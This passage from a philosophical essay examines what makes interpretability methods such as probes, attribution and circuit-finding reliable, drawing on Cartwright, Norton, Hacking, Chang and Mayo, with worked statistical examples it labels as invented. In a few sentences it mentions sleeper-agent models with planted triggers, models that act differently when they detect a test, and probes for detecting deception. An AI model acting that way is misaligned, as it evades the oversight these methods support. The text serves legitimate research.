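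According to Norton, we can make inductions safer by learning more facts. Before Lavoisier and modern chemistry, it was hard to tell which properties all samples of a substance would share. Once chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they could generalise safely from a few samples, although the abstract rules of induction had not changed. Interpretability researchers do not yet have a classification of networks or layers that would let them generalise in the same way.

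### Reliable for what?

In *The tangle of science*, Cartwright, Hardie and colleagues (2022) argue that scientific method, rigour and objectivity are not enough to guarantee reliable science, which also depends on a vast network of other scientific products, such as models, concepts, measures and devices. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they attribute reliability to complex bodies of work rather than to single statements.

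In *Reliability Trumps Truth*, Cartwright (2024) applies the idea to scientific claims. Calling a claim reliable, unlike calling it true, requires specifying what it is reliable for. She compares scientific results to goods on a shop shelf that have instructions for use on their labels. The label on Newtonian mechanics, for example, includes a warning against using it for speeds near that of light. Scientists in a field usually know these warnings even when they are unwritten. They can rely on a result for the standard uses on its label without a new argument, but any other use needs its own support.

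Removing the label is a mistake that Cartwright, following the philosopher Sharon Crasnow, calls detachment. In one of her examples, a report on a trial of a reading programme called Abracadabra attributed the improvement in pupils' reading to the programme, when the trial had measured the difference between Abracadabra and whatever the other pupils were using. A school whose current programme is much stronger than what those other pupils used should not expect the same gain. Similarly, if a study found that a probe improved on a simple keyword search, a company that already uses a second language model to read its customers' messages should not expect the same improvement from a probe.

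A claim is especially easy to detach from the work behind it when several studies lead to the same sentence. Suppose one study finds that a probe at layer 20 separates true statements from false ones, and another, on a different model, finds that adding a vector at layer 20 makes the model state more truths. Both research groups write that their model "represents truth at layer 20". A reader who sees only this sentence may infer from either study that the layer is good for both detecting falsehoods and steering, although each study supports only one of these uses.

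Researchers cannot solve the problem just by adding detail. Cartwright discusses early Covid vaccine trials, which one could describe as giving two doses "approximately 3–4 weeks apart" or "at least 3–4 weeks apart". Both descriptions are true, but only the second suggests that a longer gap might work. Likewise, a reader told that a probe succeeded "at a layer past the middle" might try layer 24, which "at layer 20 of 32" would not suggest. A more precise report is safer but less useful, and Cartwright thinks only informed judgement can settle how precise it should be.

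Cartwright concludes that reliability is a better standard for scientific claims than truth. This leaves open whether truth helps make them reliable. Someone who holds the theory view could accept her advice about labels and add that we can learn what to write on them from a good theory.

### Local verdicts in place of a global one

Localists about scientific realism give up the question of whether science as a whole gives us true theories. *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate* (Elliott 2023) distinguishes realism about science in general, about a field such as physics, about a single theory, and about a single claim, such as that a certain bacterium causes bubonic plague. Most philosophers trust some areas of science more than others, even though they argue as if realism were an attitude to all of it. Jamin Asay, Juha Saatsi and Simon Fitzpatrick have each argued for replacing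 a single verdict on science with many local ones.

Saatsi's distinction between form-driven and content-driven arguments helps to explain the appeal of this view. "The theory is successful, so it is probably true" is form-driven because it applies to any successful theory. A content-driven argument uses the evidence particular to a case. For example, Norton mentions that by the early twentieth century there were about a dozen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, which gives the size of atoms, and that they all gave roughly the same result. This agreement is strong evidence for atoms, since it would be astonishing if there were none, but it is no reason to believe in the ether or any other successful theory.

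Norton's own realism is local in a similar way. In *Small-r realism* he divides the realist's conviction into the belief that scientists have the means to learn deep truths and the belief that they have used those means successfully. He thinks only the first can be a general philosophical doctrine. The second has to be assessed separately for each science, and the results differ because the evidence for ordinary chemistry is far stronger than for any theory of quantum gravity.

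A localist about interpretability would not call probes reliable or unreliable without knowing the property, the model and the kind of claim. They would treat the linear representation hypothesis the same way, since it might have strong support for tense in one model and none for deception in another. This is a problem for any argument that, like Boyd's, starts from the reliability of methods in general. The overall accuracy of the invented company's complaint probe varies with the mix of messages, so a theory of networks could not explain it. The theory would have to explain why the probe does well on e-mails and badly on chat messages.

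### Valid uses instead of valid instruments

Psychologists have long argued about what makes a test valid. Michael Kane's argument-based account holds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the test's scores. On another account, it belongs to the test itself, so an intelligence test is valid if it measures intelligence. On Kane's account, the same test might be valid for identifying pupils who need extra help but invalid for choosing between job candidates.

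Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's account to machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard datasets for comparing models. They write M(F) for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion that someone wants to draw:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The scores imply the conclusion only when combined with the assumptions. A researcher therefore has to state the intended conclusion exactly, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

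Although Freiesleben and Zezulka do not discuss interpretability, their procedure suits a probe well. Suppose the company wants to conclude that its probe will find most complaints in next month's chat messages. The simplest conclusion to draw from a score concerns the expected accuracy on new cases from the same source, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for it. The test cases must be independent of the classifier, which rules out testing it on the messages used to fit it. They must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. If the company tested the probe only on e-mails, the test fails the second condition however many it used, and the company should limit its conclusion to e-mails.

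Other conclusions need other assumptions. In one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies, sociologists ran a competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every entry did badly. Before concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable, researchers have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the data left out something important. They have to rule out the same problems before inferring from a probe's poor accuracy that a model lacks some piece of information.

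Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts of validity as complementary. The account that places validity in the instrument concerns what a measurement is, while Kane's concerns how people can justify the conclusions they draw from a measurement. So someone can accept Kane's account and still think a probe works because it detects a direction the network uses.

### Interpretability researchers who lean this way

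In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind proposed what it called a pragmatic vision for the field. The team judges methods by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for goals that researchers cannot yet test directly. Under this policy, researchers can come to trust a method for a kind of task without first settling whether its general theory is true. But the policy concerns how to choose methods and measure progress, and does not explain why the successful methods work. It is at least as close to the testing view as to the context view.

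Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) take a more explicit philosophical position in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, writing that "Our objective is an instrumentalist one". Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, not to give a true account of what lies behind it. Li and colleagues used patterns inside small networks to predict how those networks would treat unfamiliar inputs, and the predictions succeeded even where the patterns did not produce the behaviour. They compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without first establishing how the two are connected.

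Instrumentalism does not imply the context view, because instrumentalism is about what counts as success and the context view is about why success occurs. The comparison with genetics still fits Norton's account. A correlation across a population of similar networks is a local fact that supports predictions about other members of that population, but not about a network trained on other data for another purpose.

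*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends methods that explain a model's outputs after training, including attribution methods, against the charge that they only approximate what the model does. The defence is limited to "task-specific and properly validated post-hoc methods" that scientists use as part of a wider investigation. It draws on Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, which justifies trust in an algorithm by its technical robustness, its place in scientific practice (including expert assessment), and its acceptance among scientists. For example, a biologist might use attribution scores to guess which genes matter for a disease and then test the guess in the laboratory. The test makes the investigation as a whole more reliable, but it does not show that the scores describe the model correctly, because a poor description of the model can still lead to a good guess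 about genes.

### Whether conditions of use are theory on a smaller scale

A probe is used under many conditions, including the layer, the language of the text, the type of chip and the day of the week. Someone who says that the layer matters and the day does not is relying on a belief about how networks work. If defenders of the context view need such beliefs to identify favourable conditions, their view may just be the theory view applied to smaller domains.

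*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews 2025) gives a general argument that supports this objection. It disputes the idea that machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions from data without theory. Andrews argues that observations alone never justify a generalisation, because even counting several observations as instances of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, how finely to measure it and what to leave out. Machine learning generalises from examples, so it depends on such decisions too. The argument applies directly to probes, which are small machine-learning models. Whoever builds a probe has already decided what counts as a complaint, which activations to record and what kind of classifier to fit.

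Andrews also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, if every possible pattern were equally likely, no learning procedure would do better than any other on average. For example, suppose messages are either e-mails or chat messages, and either short or long, which makes four kinds. Within each kind, either all messages are complaints or none are, and we know which is true for three of the kinds. If the two possibilities for the fourth are equally likely, any rule for guessing is right half the time. To do better, a learner has to assume something, such as that length makes no difference.

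One of Cartwright's own examples can also be used against the context view. The Black–Scholes formula, which traders use to price options, is often roughly right and sometimes badly wrong. Cartwright blames the failures on people who detached the formula from the model behind it. But John Pemberton, whose explanation she quotes, says that the model assumes future prices are lognormally distributed, and that the formula fails when actual prices are not close to that distribution. So the formula works in the contexts where the theory's assumption is approximately true, as the theory view predicts.

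Norton's account is open to the same objection. It is a fact that samples of an element share their physical properties, but this fact is also part of chemical theory, and Andrews cites Norton to support the claim that induction needs theory. Reiss (2019) goes further in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?* and argues that facts are not enough. René-Just Haüy's early theory of crystals allowed chemists to infer the form of all crystals of a substance from a single sample. The theory supported these inferences even though it was false, since a substance can crystallise in more than one form. Reiss concludes that theories, idealisations and purposes can support inductions as well as facts can.

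Reiss takes an example of an idealisation from the statistician David Freedman. Suppose 17 of 100 contacts between probation officers and the people they supervise lead to a citation for breaking the rules. If the contacts are independent, the standard error of the 17% is about 3.8 percentage points. If each citation makes an officer more likely to issue another at the next contact, the standard error could be 5.8 points. Neither assumption is exactly true, and which is good enough depends on the purpose. Similarly, if a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 sentences from only 20 articles, the sentences are not independent, and the usual formula will probably make her result look more precise than it is.

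### What facts about a single model can support

Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any background knowledge or concept of the thing under study. The theory view also needs general claims, such as the linear representation hypothesis. Using a probe may always require some background knowledge, but it does not follow that this knowledge has to include a general theory of networks.

Suppose the company draws 1,000 e-mails at random from its archive and finds that the probe is right on 95% of them. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, says that in at least 95% of such samples the measured accuracy will be within

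√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1000)) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 percentage points, of the accuracy on the whole archive. The result holds however the chatbot encodes complaints. It depends on the random draw, on the probe and the chatbot staying the same, and on correct labels. These are facts about one company and one model, together with some mathematics that has nothing to do with networks.

The company can therefore rely on its probe for the e-mails in the archive without a theory of networks. But the test does not explain why the probe is right so often. An explanation has to include some fact about the chatbot, perhaps that it encodes complaints in e-mails along a single direction at layer 20. That could be true of this one model even if most networks encoded most properties in some other way, in which case the general hypothesis would be false and the probe would still work.

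A defender of the theory view can answer that a fact of this kind is hard to establish by itself. Researchers looked for directions because they had a general hypothesis about them, and they use that hypothesis to interpret what they find. It is also unsatisfying to explain a probe's success only by the fact that this model happens to encode this property in a convenient form. If thousands of probes worked on hundreds of models and each success had a separate explanation, we would still need a general explanation for the pattern. Norton's own history of chemistry suggests the same, since chemists could generalise from few samples once they had learned something that holds for all elements.

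Both sides can grant that every use of a method needs some background knowledge, and that facts about one model can be enough for a use on that model, yet still disagree about how general the facts behind reliability are. If a theory of networks is better than a plain record of past successes and failures at predicting which models and layers will suit a probe, the theory view is right about probes. If the record does at least as well, and the reasons for success vary from model to model, the context view is right. Calling a fact about three similar models a "local condition" or a "small theory" doesn't affect which view is right.

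### The problem of too few cases

The more finely we divide contexts, the fewer cases there are in each. With 10 models, 30 layers, 20 properties and 5 kinds of text, there are 30,000 combinations, and a laboratory that tests 3,000 of them leaves 90% untested. Testing a combination on only a few items also leaves its reliability uncertain. If a probe is right on 9 of 10 test items, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If it is right on 90 of 100, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%. If a context view treats every combination as a separate case, we would therefore often be unable to say how reliable a method is.

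The shortage of cases is less serious for some claims than for others. Researchers can easily label a thousand sentences for tense, so they can get plenty of cases for a single combination of model, layer and kind of text. They have far fewer cases in which they know independently whether a model was deceiving someone, or what mechanism produced its answer.

Elliott faces the same problem in the history of science. Historical arguments about realism treat past theories as a record of how well scientific methods work. But if a method's reliability depends heavily on context, its failure in eighteenth-century chemistry may be irrelevant to present-day genetics, and the record becomes useless. Elliott proposes to group contexts by the type of difficulty they present, such as inaccessible or unfamiliar subject matter, conceptual difficulties, and subject matter that changes or reacts to being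 studied. A historian can then ask whether a method has been reliable for a given type of problem, using evidence from several fields.

Interpretability faces similar difficulties. The mechanism behind an answer is inaccessible when there is no ground truth to check a claim against, and a direction is unfamiliar when it corresponds to no human concept. A model keeps changing if its developers keep retraining it, and it reacts to being studied if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that probes succeeded in 18 of 20 studies where the property was easy to label and in 9 of 20 where experts disagreed about the labels. Someone probing for a new property whose labels experts disagree about could then expect a success rate nearer 45% than 90%, even if nobody had tried a probe on that model before.

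The grouping rests on a judgement that disagreement about labels matters and that model size, for example, does not, so the objection about hidden theory applies here too. But researchers can check this judgement against the record without a theory of how networks encode anything. If success rates vary as much within the groups as between them, the grouping is a bad one and researchers should try another. Even with a good grouping, they still need to examine the case at hand because, as Elliott stresses, only detailed local evidence can establish which difficulties it involves.

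## The view that tests of the method itself establish its reliability

Defenders of the testing view start from the point that a record of successes and failures is useful only to someone who can tell one from the other. They add that researchers can check an instrument on known cases and against controls before anyone has a correct theory of how it works. The philosophers who developed this idea were writing about laboratory instruments, and their best-known example is the microscope.

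### Why biologists trust microscopes

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking suggests that nobody understood how a microscope works until Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873. Earlier users thought that it simply bent light, as a magnifying glass does. Abbe showed that the image depends on diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass fine structures. Yet biologists had been right about much of what they saw, and they kept believing it when the theory changed. Hacking concludes that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one.

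Biologists trust what they see through a microscope partly because they can act on it. When they inject a fluid into one part of a cell with a fine glass needle, they see the fluid appear there. They also compare instruments. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, and Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer suspected that the microscope was producing them. He fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places. The two instruments use unrelated physical processes, so Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern.

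The grid is a check on microscopes because its makers know what it should look like, having drawn it at a large size and shrunk it photographically. Many different kinds of microscope show the right letters.

Hacking was writing about microscopes, but his checks have counterparts in research on neural networks. Steering and activation patching are interventions, researchers can compare the results of two methods, and a network with a mechanism they built in themselves would serve as a grid. Hacking does not claim that such checks amount to proof. Microscopists were still arguing in the 1860s about whether certain globules were real, and the globules turned out to be artefacts. He even thinks the anatomist Xavier Bichat was sensible to ban microscopes from his laboratory in 1800, because the instruments of the time were so poor.

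### Franklin's list of checks

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, added further checks for cases where there is only one kind of instrument or no way to intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists seven of them. The last column of the table applies them to interpretability, which the entry does not discuss.

| Check | Example from physics | Possible counterpart in interpretability |
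|---|---|---|
| Calibration on a known case | A new spectrometer reproduces the known lines of hydrogen | A method finds a mechanism that researchers put into a network |
| Reproducing an expected artefact | The spectrum of a sample in oil also shows the oil | A probe also picks up a word that researchers added to one class of texts |
| Ruling out other explanations | Dust, lightning and faulty transmission could not explain signals from Saturn's rings | Sentence length and vocabulary cannot explain a probe's accuracy |
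| Order in the results themselves | Galileo's spots of light near Jupiter moved like a small planetary system | Activations for the months fall in calendar order around a circle |
| Agreement with a theory of the object | The W particle had the mass that theory predicted | A direction behaves as a well-supported theory of networks predicts |
| An instrument built on a good theory | Electron microscopes and radio telescopes | An attribution method that assumes linearity, used on a linear network |
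| Statistical argument | A bump in the data is too large to be due to chance | A score is too high for a network that has learned nothing |

Two of the checks on Franklin's list, agreement with a theory of the object and reliance on a theory of the instrument, require a theory that researchers already have good reason to accept, so not all of the list fits the testing view. Interpretability has few such theories, so its researchers have to rely mainly on the other five checks. According to the encyclopedia, no check or combination of checks guarantees a correct result.

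Even a purely statistical check depends on how researchers use it. Particle physicists used to accept a bump three standard deviations above the background as a sign of a new particle. Chance produces a deviation of that size in 0.27% of the places they look. By the 1960s they were plotting so many graphs each year that some such bumps were bound to appear by chance, so they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which chance produces in 0.0064% of places.

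### Thermometers before an accepted theory of heat

Calibrating an instrument requires known values to check it against, and the first makers of thermometers had none. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid in a tube, they had to know how the liquid expands as it warms, but to find that out by experiment, they needed a thermometer (Hasok Chang, *Inventing Temperature*, 2004).

Investigators worked around the problem by improving their instruments in stages. Sensations of hot and cold were good enough to show that liquids in tubes rise in warmer surroundings. The tubes ranked temperatures more consistently than touch did, and people began to use them to correct their sensations. Investigators next looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, to mark a scale. They found that the temperature of boiling water varied more than they expected and that the steam above it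 was steadier. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from the results of the previous one and may correct them.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without relying on any theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed close together, so he preferred them. He did assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, a much weaker assumption than a theory of heat.

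This history is a problem for Boyd's claim that a science needs an approximately true theory before its methods can become reliable. Boyd could answer that air thermometers worked because air expands almost steadily with temperature, whether or not Regnault had a theory that implied this. That would explain their reliability, but Regnault's justification for preferring them came from his tests, not from this fact.

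### Severe tests

Passing a test is good evidence only if the method could easily have failed it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has built an account of science on this idea. In her view, data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

Suppose the invented company claims that its complaint probe is right more than 80% of the time. It tries the probe on 10 messages and gets 9 right. A probe with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would do at least this well 38% of the time, so the test was not severe. If the probe instead gets 90 out of 100 right, the score is the same, but a probe with a true accuracy of 80% would do at least this well only about 0.6% of the time, so the claim has passed a severe test.

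David Watson, who writes on the philosophy of machine learning, applied Mayo's standard to interpretability in 2022. He charged that the great majority of methods for explaining a model's outputs come with no estimate of their error rates, so they fail even minimal standards of severe testing. His main targets were LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods that approximate a complicated model near one input by a weighted sum of its features. The weights can depend heavily on how large a region the approximation covers. For example, suppose a model's output is f(x) = x³ − x, and a researcher wants to know how x affects the output near x = 0. One simple answer is the slope of the straight line between the outputs at x = −w and x = w:

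[f(w) − f(−w)] / 2w = w² − 1

The slope is −0.75 for w = 0.5, zero for w = 1, and 3 for w = 2, so the same feature appears to lower the output, have no effect, or raise it, depending on w. Watson proposes that researchers show how the weights and their standard errors change with the size of the region.

Leavitt and Morcos had made a similar complaint before Watson. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they argued that researchers relied too much on attractive pictures, seldom said what result would prove them wrong, and too rarely verified the methods themselves. Watson acknowledged exceptions, and some later work includes explicit hypothesis tests. In 2024, for example, Claudia Shi and colleagues published tests for circuits, the sets of components supposed to produce a behaviour.

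### Comparing a finding with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general procedure for such tests. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so some seemed to respond to the photographs by chance. The paper lists similar results in interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps have produced plausible findings on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

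The proposal is to treat an interpretability method as a statistical estimator, a rule for working out an unknown quantity from limited data. The researcher first states which questions an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The risk of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average, over the questions q, of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

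For a linear probe, each question is which label belongs to an activation, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and D is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If even the best allowed explanation has a high risk, the researcher has allowed the wrong kind of explanation. The paper suggests approaching the linear representation hypothesis by measuring how much error remains when only linear features are allowed. This would make a dispute about background theory partly a matter of measurement.

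The researcher also reports how much the result varies with the data and settings, and compares it with a null model, which is an explicit alternative that lacks the mechanism in question. The null model is often a network with the same architecture but random parameters.

The numbers in the following comparison are invented. At layer 4 of the chatbot, the company's probe is right on 81% of 400 test messages, half of which are complaints. Guessing would give 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the result looks overwhelming. The company then makes 99 copies of the chatbot with random parameters and fits a probe to each in the same way. These probes are right 76% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 11 of them reach 81% or more. The p-value is roughly the probability of a score at least this high if the chatbot's training had made no difference:

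p = (1 + 11) / (1 + 99) = 0.12

The 1 in each bracket counts the real network along with the random ones, so p can never be zero. At layer 4, p is 0.12, which is too high to rule out that training contributed nothing. At layer 20, the probe is right on 90% of the messages and none of the 99 random networks does as well, so p is 1/100 = 0.01. The company should add that the 90% is uncertain by about 3 points either way, because it comes from only 400 messages.

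The company should also say how many layers it tried. If it tested 30 layers and training had made no difference at any of them, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.01 is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, assuming the tests are independent. Running many tests without correcting for their number also produced the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 30, and the company would then need at least 599 random networks to get a p-value that low.

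The paper's own experiments use small, older models. In BERT, a language model from 2018, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a model from 2023, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that enter the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

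Probes on random networks can succeed by detecting real information. A word like "awful" is good evidence of a bad review, and information about which words a text contains can survive a pass through random layers. The claim that information about sentiment is present may therefore be true of both the trained and the random network, but the comparison undermines the claim that the trained network learned to compute it.

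### When several explanations pass the same test

Beating a null model does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a system that has one input, either 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Suppose a researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The circuits {A} and {B} each reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, because they are the same size.

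More interventions settle which explanation is correct. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. An explanation that includes only A fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Only {A, B} passes every test. These tests rule out the other explanations, which no preference for simplicity could do, but the researcher already knew which interventions would separate the candidates. Finding those interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem.

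### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers have also built transformers whose mechanisms they know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles a short program, such as one that counts how often each token occurs, directly into a transformer's parameters. The program supplies the ground truth, like the letters on Hacking's grid. But compiled parameters can look very different from trained ones. For InterpBench (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues instead trained small transformers so that chosen components carry out the steps of a known program and the other components have no effect on the output.

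A network of this kind lets researchers measure a method's error rates. In a hypothetical network with 200 connections, 12 belong to the mechanism. A method selects 15 connections, 9 of them correctly. It has found 75% of the mechanism (9/12), and 60% of its selections are correct (9/15). It has also wrongly selected 6 of the 188 connections outside the mechanism, or about 3.2%.

Models with a planted behaviour, such as the sleeper agents described earlier, provide less ground truth. Researchers know which trigger they planted but not how the network recognises it, so they can check whether a method detects the behaviour but not whether it describes the mechanism correctly.

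### Reading single neurons as a measurement

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to turn the reading of single neurons into a calibrated measurement. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP, and its activation is a single number. Researchers usually decide what a neuron responds to by looking at a few hand-written prompts or a sample of real text, and they give no unit or margin of error. Wilam studies how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code, respond to Python elements such as the "for" loop.

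The method begins with a list of everything that can vary around the loop, including variable names, nesting and length. A program generates prompts by drawing each factor at its usual rate in a collection of about 250,000 public Python files. Set A contains the loop. Set B contains the same word in a different role, for example inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code, which shows the mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ of each neuron's activation at a given kind of position. Every activation x then becomes

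z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

and a neuron's score is its average z on set A minus its average on set B. With invented numbers, a neuron that averages 3.7 on set A and 3.3 on set B, with a spread of 0.2, scores 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. Another neuron with the same difference but a spread of 20 scores only 0.02.

Wilam generates the prompts twice and uses the distance between the two sets of scores as a unit of noise. The method must go through nine checks on the model in question before anyone reads the scores. Two are pass-or-fail and compare the scores with null results. In one, the researcher shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the real scores must stand out from the shuffled ones. The other seven restrict what the researcher may claim. For example, changing the proportions of the factors in the prompts moved the scores by a median of 2.34 noise units, so scores are comparable only for the same mix of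 prompts.

These checks in effect specify the conditions of use in detail, and Wilam requires new checks for each new model. They show that the scores are repeatable and do not come from the arithmetic alone. But no independently known value exists for how strongly a neuron responds to a loop, so the checks do not calibrate the method the way physicists calibrate a spectrometer against hydrogen. Wilam also does not measure some conditions, including longer prompts and the difference between generated prompts and real code.

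### Consistency without a known answer

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose criteria for cases with no ground truth, which they consider the normal situation for attribution methods. Their first criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to a single method. The method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. If z₁ and z₂ are two inputs with their outputs, X(z₁) and X(z₂) are the explanations, and d′ and d measure the distances between cases and between explanations, then

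d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

The second condition rules out methods that return the same picture for everything. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since different cases sometimes have the same explanation. Saliency maps that hardly change when researchers randomise the network violate a version of the condition that applies to whole networks.

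Their other criterion, explanatory robustness, requires several methods with the same goal to agree about the same case and disagree when they explain different cases. In some studies, LIME and SHAP failed this criterion because they rarely agreed with each other.

Schuster and Boge regard both criteria as necessary for trust but accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong. They note that nobody has yet measured how well passing the criteria predicts correctness. The result can also depend on the distance measure, which they leave to the context. If a researcher compares networks only by their outputs, two networks that sort lists by different steps count as similar, and a method that correctly gives them different explanations fails the test.

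### Carrying a calibration over to a new network

Success on known cases does not by itself show that a method will work on unknown ones. Chang's history gives the example of the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who in the 1780s measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. To convert his readings to degrees Fahrenheit, he assumed that the clay kept shrinking at a steady rate well beyond the range in which he had compared it with another measure. He put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F, when it is about 1,763°F.

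A method can become less trustworthy in a new setting even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose researchers apply the circuit-finding method from the invented example to a network with 200,000 connections, of which 120 belong to the mechanism. It again finds 75% of these (90 connections) and wrongly names 3.2% of the others (about 6,400). Fewer than 2% of the connections it names are now correct, compared with 60% before.

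This objection makes reliability depend on context again, because error rates from one kind of network may not hold for another, and even the same rates can have different implications there. Where researchers can repeat the test on the new network, they need no general theory. They usually cannot do this for claims about mechanisms in a large trained network, because they do not know the correct answer to check the method against. They then have to judge how closely the new network resembles the test networks, and Boyd's point that such judgements rest on theory applies again.

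### What a null model assumes

The result of a comparison also depends on the null model. If the company had shuffled the labels of its messages instead of randomising the chatbot, probes fitted to the shuffled labels would have been right about half the time. The score of 81% at layer 4 would easily have beaten them, although it did not clearly beat the random networks. The results differ because shuffling the labels tests whether the activations carry any information about complaints, while randomising the network tests whether training added any. In the Pythia experiment, the researchers kept the trained input vectors and randomised only the later layers, which tests whether those layers contribute anything.

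The right null model depends on the claim under test. Since that claim is one of the conditions of use, this objection also makes reliability depend on context. It involves a little theory too, because the researcher has to assume that the null network lacks the mechanism and is otherwise a fair comparison. If its activations differ in scale or arrangement from those of a trained network, they may be easier or harder for a probe to classify for reasons unrelated to learning. But the researcher made the null network, so she can check many of these assumptions directly.

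### Agreement between methods that share an error

Suppose two methods each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 64/68, or about 94%, of cases. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so their agreement is no more evidence of a correct answer than one method's result alone.

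Skaer had good reason to think his two microscopes would not share an error, because physics shows that they work in unrelated ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this judgement relies on theory. But that theory is about light and electrons and, as Hacking notes, is independent of the cells under the microscope. In interpretability, the theory behind the instruments is often about the thing they are examining. Linear probes, most steering methods and sparse autoencoders all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, so where it is false, all three may be wrong at once.

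Researchers need some theory of how networks encode information to tell which methods are independent. They can partly avoid relying on theory by counting shared errors on networks with known mechanisms. If two methods are each wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, independent errors would coincide on about 4 of them. If they coincide on 15, the methods are largely making the same mistakes. A low count on small networks is encouraging, but the same two methods could still fail together on a large one.

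## Does a successful probe show that its theory is true?

Many interpretability methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, and much of the evidence for it comes from successful probes. How strongly this evidence supports the hypothesis depends on what exactly the hypothesis claims and on what else could make a probe accurate.

### The probe and the hypothesis in symbols

From an activation h, a linear probe with weight vector w and bias b computes the score

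s = w·h + b

and predicts that a property is present when s exceeds a threshold, usually 0. If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, for example, the activation (3, 1) scores 4 and counts as a case of the property, while (1, 2) scores −1 and does not. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which deals with detecting deception, includes two common ways of choosing w. Logistic regression turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to fit the labels. The mass-mean probe takes the average activation of the deceptive examples, subtracts the average of the honest ones and uses the difference as w.

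The hypothesis is harder to write down, because researchers mean different things by it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adopt a distinction between a weak version, on which networks represent some of the features they use as directions, and a strong version, on which they represent all of them that way. They also propose a more exact definition, which applies to one model, one layer, one feature y and one distribution D of inputs. The model represents y linearly at that layer if there are weights and a bias for which

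average over x in D of loss(w·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where the loss measures the error of the prediction and ε is the error we are willing to tolerate. In these terms, the weak version claims that the inequality holds for at least one feature the network uses, and the strong version that it holds for every such feature. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some".

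This definition creates a difficulty for the theory view. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the inequality means only that some linear probe makes few errors on D. A probe that does well on new inputs from D therefore shows that the hypothesis is true of that model, layer, feature and distribution. But the hypothesis cannot explain why the probe does well, because it is another description of the same fact. An explanation needs a theory that claims more. Lee and colleagues provide one addition, a separate definition of use, under which a network uses a linear representation if changing it in a specified way produces the corresponding change in the output.

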